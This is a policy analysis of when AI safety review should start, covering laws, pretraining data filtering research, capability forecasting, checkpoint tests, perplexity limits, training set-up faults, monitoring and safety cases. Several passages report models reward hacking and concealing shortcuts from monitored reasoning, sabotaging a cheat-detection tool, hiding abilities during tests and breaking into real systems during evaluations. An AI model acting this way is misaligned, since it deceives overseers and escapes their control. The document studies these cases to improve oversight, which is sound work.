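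Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. A company that fails to file one can be fined $1,000 a day. The regulator may add reporting requirements, so it could start asking about planned models, but the law gives it no explicit power to refuse one.

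### The White House accord and China's rules

The United States had no binding federal rule of this kind by early December 2026. It did have the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, companies monitor what their models can do and how they behave "during training and deployment". An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each assess the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this work. The accord leaves open the possibility that governments will eventually turn these measures into law.

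The companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

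These are calendar dates, unconnected to any model's development. An auditor hired on December 31 might arrive halfway through one model's training and a week after another's release. Neither training nor release would have to wait for the auditor's opinion. The accord could still matter for early review because it covers training and brings in an outsider, but the companies would have to decide when the auditor reviews a model and what happens if the auditor objects.

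China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to get their training data lawfully. A service that could sway public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in China. They also mostly address illegal content, so it is hard to infer from them how China would handle a model that could, for example, attack a power grid.

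### Which stages the rules reach

| Rules | Data | Training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Copyright policy and public summary of content | Notice to the Commission, plus lighter tests by signatories | Covered by the Code, unclear under the Act | Evaluation, plus a Model Report from signatories | Reports of serious incidents |
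| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | No set test or report | Framework and regular summaries to the state | Public transparency report | Incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing specific | Company details on file before development | Framework and regular summaries to the state | Public transparency report | Incident reports within 72 hours |
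| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | Monitoring | Not singled out | No set review | Monitoring |
| China's interim measures | Lawful sources | No separate review | Not covered | Security assessment and registration for some services | Removal of illegal content |

None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to approve a plan, dataset or training run before training begins. European data protection law comes closest because it requires companies to consult the regulator about high remaining risks, but that would not help a reviewer worried about biological weapons. The EU, California and New York do not require outside approval before release either, so requiring it before training would be a much bigger change than moving an existing approval requirement to an earlier stage.

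### Should the law require approval before training?

The Centre for Future Generations argues that governments should decide which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development. It worries that someone could steal a finished model. It also worries about relying on tests, because a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Even if a model passed, someone could use further training, for as little as $200, to remove its safeguards. Some future agents may also keep learning while they work, which would make it hard to say when training had ended and a review before release was due.

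Harm can also occur during internal use. Delaney and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, and California's law did not require a public report on it during the six weeks in between.

These are good reasons to doubt that a check at release is enough, but most of them can be addressed without approval before training. A regulator worried about internal use could require a review just before staff get access, when there is a model to test. If cheap retraining can remove safeguards, the company needs to protect the weights and consider carefully whether to publish them. The case for approval before training is strongest for a model so dangerous that nobody should have it, even in a locked laboratory, because a review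 after training could not undo a theft.

The main objection, drawn from Collingridge's dilemma, is that regulators know least at that point. In February, the imaginary developer could not show officials what its new model would do. Even Anthropic, under its early testing policy, could not confidently predict what its own larger models would do. Officials in that position might approve almost everything, making approval a formality, or block models that would have been safe.

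Requiring approval would also slow research. Expensive chips might sit idle while officials deliberated, although a company could avoid some of this by applying while it was still planning. Changes of plan are harder to deal with, because researchers adjust the data and methods during a run, and somebody would have to decide which changes needed a new application. A high computing threshold would exempt university laboratories and small companies, but not the largest companies, where many safety researchers work.

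American politicians have so far been wary of much weaker rules. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they began training it, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's original RAISE Act would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped that ban. Critics had warned that the original bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A rule that depended on predicting a model's abilities would be even harder to make specific.

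A narrower rule could avoid much of that difficulty by covering only what officials can check before training. They could inspect the security around the weights, the data filters and the plan for monitoring the run, and ask which test results would make the company stop. The EU could add this review to its existing notice process, since the Commission may receive the notice before training starts. The Commission would have to ask for more than proof of the model's size, and lawmakers would have to give it the power to block training.

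## What changes when review starts with the training data?

A reviewer who joins before pre-training can keep a model from learning a subject at all, whereas nobody can yet reliably remove that knowledge from a finished model. Most of the evidence on what such a review could achieve comes from experiments, nearly all on models much smaller than the leading ones.

### Sources, rights and exclusions

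Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* lists questions for developers to ask about a data source before they use it: what rights they have to the data, whether someone could have tampered with it, and whether the people it describes know about this use. Google warns that a company may have to retrain or retire a model trained on unauthorised data. It also recommends recording where each dataset came from and every change made to it. Without that record, a company that later discovers a bad source can't tell which of its models used it.

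A reviewer can also exclude material the company obtained lawfully, such as home addresses or methods for making nerve agents, and add text the team thinks will improve the model's behaviour.

Some developers already filter their training data for some risks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for "individual harms" to future models. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for a model whose weights it published in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, partly because they worry about copyright claims. Outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough a company's filter was.

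### What late checks cost

Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about $3,000 a book. According to the court's order, the company later bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and scanned them, which the judge held was fair use. If a reviewer had been able to insist on this approach in 2021, Anthropic would have paid for a used copy and some scanning for each book. It would also have taken longer, which may have mattered more than the expense to a new company with larger rivals.

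LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which a German non-profit released in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. The non-profit withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not change models that developers had already trained on the original. The Stanford team found many of the images by using existing databases of digital fingerprints, so much the same check was possible before release.

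A reviewer can check a dataset for illegal images, but predicting a model's behavior from the dataset is much harder. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that one image generator, trained on data with every unsafe picture filtered out, still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. Further training on only safe pictures raised the rate to 25.3%. Removing illegal images is still right, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well.

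### A two-step filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used biology related to such weapons. Their filter had to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so its first step used little compute.

First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The researchers had a language model compile this list from 24,453 documents on the subject. The program keeps any document with fewer than two blocklisted terms and sends the rest to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the program removes those above a chosen threshold.

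O'Brien and colleagues applied both steps to the higher-quality data used at the end of one model's pre-training. Of every 1,000 documents, about 906 passed the keyword search and 94 went to the classifier, which cleared 44 and rejected 50.

The filter can remove useful text, such as an article on vaccine production (a false alarm), or leave dangerous text in (a miss). The classifier can correct the keyword search's false alarms but not its misses, because it only receives documents the search flagged. A dangerous passage in a language the blocklist doesn't cover would therefore stay in the training data.

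Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more of the dangerous text but also discards more good science. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but somebody has to decide how many vaccine articles the company will give up to catch one additional dangerous document. A policy reviewer can make that decision well before there is a model.

Adding a second step to a data filter doesn't always help. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model with written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when the team used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differed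 too much from the artificial ones. A reviewer should therefore ask for results from a small model trained on the filtered data as well as the classifier's test scores.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strictest filter used only the keyword search and removed between 8% and 9% of documents. In the two-step version, the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing operations needed for training.

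On the harder of two tests of the unwanted biology knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

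Filtering the training data failed when the prompt supplied the information. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, a filtered model could answer questions about it nearly as well as an unfiltered one. A model with a search tool might find such papers itself. One of the later safeguards helped in this case, which is a good reason to combine it with filtering, but no combination held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given relevant text.

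Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter cut a medium-sized model's accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance, but that advantage was only 8.7 points before filtering. The result shows that a company can filter its own data without noticeable damage to the model's other skills. It is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

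Evidence so far suggests that filtering training data has a greater effect on larger models, even though they might be expected to piece together missing knowledge from whatever slips through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this pattern when they used filtering to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They could also remove individual tokens, which spares the rest of a useful document. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model filtered by removing whole documents.

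*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) reports a similar trend in specialised biology models of up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so a company would still be extrapolating, but the trend suggests that filtering has more effect as models grow.

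### Removing knowledge afterwards

A company that discovers the problem after training can filter the data then and retrain the model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put one training run for a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. The extra computing needed to filter late grows with the size of the model, because a bigger model takes more computing to train on the same text, while filtering that text takes no more.

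The alternative that takes less computation is "unlearning", a group of methods that try to remove a subject from a finished model. One common method trains the model a little further so that text on the subject produces scrambled activity inside it, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. The model then answers questions on the subject badly. But this training seems to leave most of the knowledge in place and mainly block the model from using it, and a little more training can remove the block.

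Recent tests support this explanation. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with their best token filter needed 13 times as much text to acquire medical knowledge as an unlearned model needed to recover it. When they filtered whole documents instead, the ratio was only 1.5, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over a different set of later safeguards. The advantage of filtering evidently depends on the filter and on the method it is compared with.

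Researchers are also trying to combine the durability of filtering with more choice after training about what a model knows. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the company AE Studio, that stores each sensitive subject in a separate, removable part of the model during pre-training. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the virology part worked about as well as never training on virology. With four removable parts, one training run yields 16 versions of the model, so a company could give a biosecurity laboratory a version that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. The company could wait until release to choose who gets which version, but somebody would have to label the virology text before training. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

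*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes a model away from the unwanted subject during pre-training. This made medical knowledge harder to restore, though only in models of up to about a billion parameters.

### Models with published weights

The case for filtering training data is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it then gives up most of its control over how they are used. For that reason, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.AI (the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI) want developers to take more of their precautions before and during training. Anyone who downloads the model can switch off a separate filter on its answers, but doing so won't reveal knowledge that the model never learned.

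The data reviewer therefore has to know before training begins whether managers plan to publish the model. If managers decide only after seeing how good the finished model is, they can still test it and withhold it, but filtering the training data would then mean retraining the model.

Researchers disagree about how much protection filtering the training data provides. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that anyone who already had suitable text could restore the knowledge missing from O'Brien's models for about $50 of computing time. Restoring the viral knowledge in their own largest model cost less than $80, and the necessary protein sequences are public. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be harder to get than computing time. The biology collection they used cost more than $200,000 to create, together with related datasets and tests. If they are right, a filter may stop an amateur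 but probably not a well-funded laboratory.

The filter also creates a new hazard by collecting everything it rejects in one place. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the data their filter rejected. A company's data reviewer would need to decide whether to delete such a collection and, if not, who may keep it.

### What a filter cannot separate

Filtering works for biological weapons because relatively few documents contain the crucial facts. Harmful programming knowledge is much harder to separate from useful knowledge. Someone who attacks a bank's software needs many of the same skills as the engineer who repairs it, and those skills come from ordinary code. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A data filter would have been a poor answer to OpenAI's worries about Astra's hacking ability, since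 removing enough code to reduce that ability would probably have ruined the model's ability to program.

Even in biology, filtering out risky data can also remove useful science. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly made a model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical data made a model slightly worse at biology. A developer may accept this in a general chatbot but not in a model for vaccine researchers.

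Discarding text may also hurt model performance more as companies run short of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when computing power is plentiful and data is scarce, a language model can perform best if its training data isn't filtered at all. The finding concerns filters that remove low-quality text, so it doesn't directly count against a narrow safety filter. But it suggests that engineers will increasingly object to a crude keyword search that removes one document in twelve.

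Filtering is also a weak way to change what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it knows. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues found that removing toxic text sometimes left a model easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training. They therefore also rewrote harmful material in a safer form, keeping as much of the information as they could. O'Brien and colleagues discuss the finding and suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but no special knowledge to be abusive. It may even need some examples of abuse to learn what to avoid.

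### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and gave them thousands of short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from its data cut this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AIs that behave well, which made up about 1% of the data, cut it to 9%.

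Much of the improvement remained after post-training, but the models trained on the added documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Each scenario was also a single question with two possible answers, which is very different from the work of an agent that runs for hours.

The timing of additions seems to matter less than the timing of removals. After post-training, the model that had seen the invented documents throughout pre-training chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that had seen them only in the last 1% of training before post-training. An early start may still help, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a benefit from starting within the first fifth of pre-training. But a reviewer who joins halfway through a run can still add good examples, while the model has already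 learned from any data the team should have removed.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini, and added reasoning training. It reports that documents about good and bad AIs still changed the model's answers to scenarios like those in the documents. In realistic tests with software tools, the two kinds of document made no significant difference on average. The researchers left out the usual safety training and used only one collection of documents, so other versions might work better.

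More encouragingly, Anthropic has reported that training on documents about its written principles for Claude, and on stories about admirable AIs, improved the model's behaviour, and that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

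The influence of training data can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues worked with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes according to a charter, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

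The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The new model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. A reviewer who had approved the original 190 million tokens could not have foreseen this, and one who only questioned the finished model would have missed the change.

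## What changes when review comes before and during training?

Reviewers who approve the training data still cannot predict how the model will behave, because a small number of later examples can change its behaviour. They can also forecast the model's abilities from smaller models before training, and test checkpoints during it. They can examine the training set-up too, including the model's tasks, rewards, tools and network access. Two well-documented faults were in the set-up, and a reviewer might have found them before training began.

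### Forecasting from smaller models

Engineers who want to forecast a large model first train a series of small ones by the same method. They measure each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows:

loss = floor + a ÷ (computing power)^b

The engineers choose a, b and the floor so that the curve fits the small models' losses, then use the curve to predict the loss of the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power.

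Forecasts of specific abilities, such as whether the model will be able to break into a network, are more useful to a reviewer but have been less reliable. OpenAI also forecast how many programming problems GPT-4 would solve, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and OpenAI had left out the fifteen hardest problems. On a separate reasoning test, earlier models had scored lower as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

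Forecasting is difficult partly because errors compound over many steps. Suppose a simulated break-in takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. A small model that manages 70% per step will finish fewer than one attempt in a thousand, so a forecaster who records only completed break-ins will have only zeros to extrapolate from. Scoring each step separately helps if the testers know what the steps are.

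Forecasts are still useful for deciding what to prepare, though they are poor evidence for declaring an untrained model safe. In its first safety framework, as reproduced in AGORA, OpenAI promised to forecast risks so that it would have time to prepare safety and security measures. If a forecast suggests that a model could be good at hacking by June, the developer has enough reason to start building a more secure research environment in March, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

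### Testing a half-finished model

Reviewers can test a checkpoint during training, and OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for tests of dangerous abilities during development as well as before deployment. But a checkpoint that has only learned to continue text can look much weaker than the finished model. If a tester asks it to find the flaw in a program, it may write another similar exam question instead of answering.

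A model's capabilities can change a lot after pre-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss after pre-training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same pattern across the industry, where companies have made dramatic improvements in mathematics and software work by training existing models further. A reviewer who had tested only the pre-trained model behind o3 would have missed most of its new capabilities.

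Testers can close some of the gap by briefly fine-tuning the checkpoint, connecting it to tools and letting it try each task many times. Repeated tries matter because a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. Testers can also compare the checkpoint with one from the same point in the previous model's training, because they know how that model turned out. But the company has probably improved its post-training since then, which would make the comparison misleading.

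Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can draw out of a model everything that internet users eventually will, so a company should set its thresholds to allow for the gap. This applies even more to a checkpoint. A low score on a hacking test is only weak evidence that a training run is safe to continue, though a high score is a good reason to stop it.

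### When should a review start?

Testing takes time, so companies need a rule for when to do it. Early rules were based on computing power. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, which was stricter than Anthropic's fourfold rule and Google's sixfold rule. On a run that uses 100 times as much effective compute as the last tested model, OpenAI's rule requires six tests, Anthropic's three and Google's two. Even under OpenAI's rule, the last test comes at 64 times the earlier model's compute, with about a third of the run left.

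Such rules can also miss gains from reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, this training probably yields more improvement for the same computing power than further pre-training.

Scheduling reviews by elapsed time is harder to game. A review every three months eventually covers every new model, along with better tools and better ways of using existing models. But the company may train and start using a model between two reviews. Test scores are closest to what reviewers care about, but somebody has to run the tests first, and they cover only the dangers somebody has written a test for. A company can partly address this by running inexpensive automatic tests often and starting a full review when a score jumps.

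In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Lower perplexity means the model is better at predicting the next token. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

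Perplexity is especially useful to reviewers because engineers can forecast it. Before a run, they could estimate roughly when the model would reach the limit, then check that estimate at every checkpoint without first training the model to follow instructions.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 and published his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the argument, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to get more out of that stage, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also spend the time finding better ways to train models.

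A measure of pre-training can miss much of the progress between models, as OpenAI's own figures show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had much the same perplexity, despite being nearly three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period, including reasoning models. The comparison may be somewhat distorted, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Reviewers therefore could not use even a well-chosen limit to work out which dangers to look for.

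Companies might also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, and it might be unclear whether an unusual training method counted as a trick. Like Kaplan, Larsen and his coauthors expect companies to keep discovering better methods while they wait at the limit, and they warn that progress could be very quick once it was lifted. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm.

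The incentive to do more reinforcement learning may matter most for the timing of review, because that stage can teach a model bad habits as well as skills. Perplexity looks better as a trigger for review than as a limit, because a company has less reason to game a number that only triggers a test. Since perplexity misses reinforcement learning, the company can also use test scores and set dates to trigger reviews during that stage.

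### Faults in the training set-up

In reinforcement learning, a grader awards the model points for each task. If the task is to repair a program, the grader might run checks and give full marks if they all pass. A reviewer can read the task and the grader's rules beforehand and ask whether a model could get full marks without repairing the program. The reviewer can also ask why the model needs a particular tool and whether it needs a network connection.

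*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a mistake of this kind went unnoticed. Engineers meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, partly because the model learned not to mention them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

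Testers who read the model's reasoning just before release would have seen far fewer shortcuts and might well have thought the training had worked. They could have found the shortcuts by checking the work itself, but they would have needed figures from before the penalty to see that the model had become less open about them. A reviewer of the set-up had a much easier job, because they could check which text the penalty covered without a trained model. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Every later review also uses the reasoning as evidence, so this fault made those reviews worse.

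Anthropic studied a related fault in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pre-trained model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

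The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, after which it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some longer tasks with tools. Release testers who relied on chat questions would have passed it, while release testers who used realistic long tasks would probably have caught the problem. But they would have seen only the misbehaviour, not its cause, and the most effective remedies all involved changing the training. One was to stop the model from cheating during training. Another was to tell it in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

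The study does not show how often this happens in an ordinary run, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats. But it does show that one line of instructions can make a large difference, and a release reviewer might never see that line.

Reviewers can't read every task when there are many thousands of them. If 1% have a flaw, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one flawed task, which is enough for a reviewer to learn that a problem exists. But a collection of 100,000 tasks would still contain about a thousand flawed ones, and someone would have to find them with automated tools.

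Reviewers also have to guess which flaws matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Most arguments about whether a particular reward encourages deception are now qualitative. With reliable measurements, a reviewer could say how strongly it does so. The method dates from December 2026, so it is too early to expect companies to have built reviews around it.

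### When the test itself does harm

Testing for a dangerous ability requires a model that may have it. Constantin reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was undergoing such a test, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic disclosed four incidents that year in which its models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Meta had reported similar problems.

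A review just before release would have come too late in any of these cases. Testing early without first reviewing the test would not have helped either, because the harm occurred during testing. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run that used tools. It had ranked the stages by risk and placed some testing too low.

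Reviewers need to test a model to learn how capable it is, but they also need to know how capable it is to contain the test. A sensible approach is to prepare for the top of the forecast range, because underestimating the model can harm people outside the company who never agreed to the experiment, which is worse than wasting some money and time by overestimating it.

In OpenAI's newer monitoring, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so a model could have carried on for an hour. 日本時事新聞 reported that by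 November OpenAI was training its models offline, that a run stopped automatically if monitoring detected that the model had reached the internet, and that staff could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### A safety case before the run continues

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning would let a reviewer approve or reject these precautions. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how the process should work.

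The training team writes the argument and must explain how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the research environment contains the model, and how monitoring would catch a failure. The evidence includes automated and human checks of the training tasks, adjustments to the graders, and testers' continual attempts to find weaknesses in the containment. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

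A colleague from outside the training team then writes a dissenting report, checking the argument for flaws and estimating the risk separately, and the team must answer it. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

Approval can lapse. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run pauses automatically. The company should also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw. These are good defaults because they prevent a run from continuing when everyone is too busy to look at it.

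凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions a further requirement that the company be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for, such as writing training data or grading another model's answers. Reviewers who find the fault early may have one model to repair, but after six months they may also have to check its successors.

OpenAI's guidelines would make the leaders who run the training accountable for the safety case and for any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. AstraZeneca's experience suggests that such incentives matter, since its teams kept weak drugs in testing partly because managers rewarded them for it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. They concern reinforcement learning, so a pre-training run could begin without a safety case.

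There is also disagreement about whether anyone can write a convincing safety case. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to answer for things they cannot control if they draw it too widely. For a training run, the boundary might include only the model and its isolated environment, or every service the environment shares with the rest of the company. Long doubts that established methods will settle such questions for highly capable AI.

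Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, so reviewers would fall back on unprincipled judgement under heavy commercial pressure. He thinks companies would then carry on as before, with the reviewers' approval. He is mainly criticising safety cases for deployment, but this objection applies at least as well to training, where there is less evidence. He also worries that a company will avoid tests that might reveal bad behaviour if such a result could halt its work.

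Feakins and colleagues criticize documents that merely confirm a decision, which they call "paper safety". They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for pre-training, because a choice at one stage can affect the risk at another. OpenAI's dissenting report and individual vetoes partly address the first objection. To address the second, the company would have to carry the argument for each training run forward into its decisions about staff use and release.

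### The price of stopping

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power a monitored model uses to generate its outputs. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the model's weights, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the whole run. For example, if generating outputs takes 60 of every 100 units of computing power, monitoring adds 12 units. eWeek's comparison to a fifth of a computing cluster is therefore too high.

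Pauses are more disruptive. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold beyond the two-week pause announced in August 2026, while staff used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026).

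OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause began little more than three weeks after the large run restarted. One careful review before the restart was not enough, which supports the guidelines' idea that approval should lapse when new problems appear.

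The obvious objection is that a company that stops gives its rivals the lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI makes this argument about any developer that holds back alone and describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for dropping its promise to pause. Westover, who wants AI development to slow down, accepts that reviews could delay it long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

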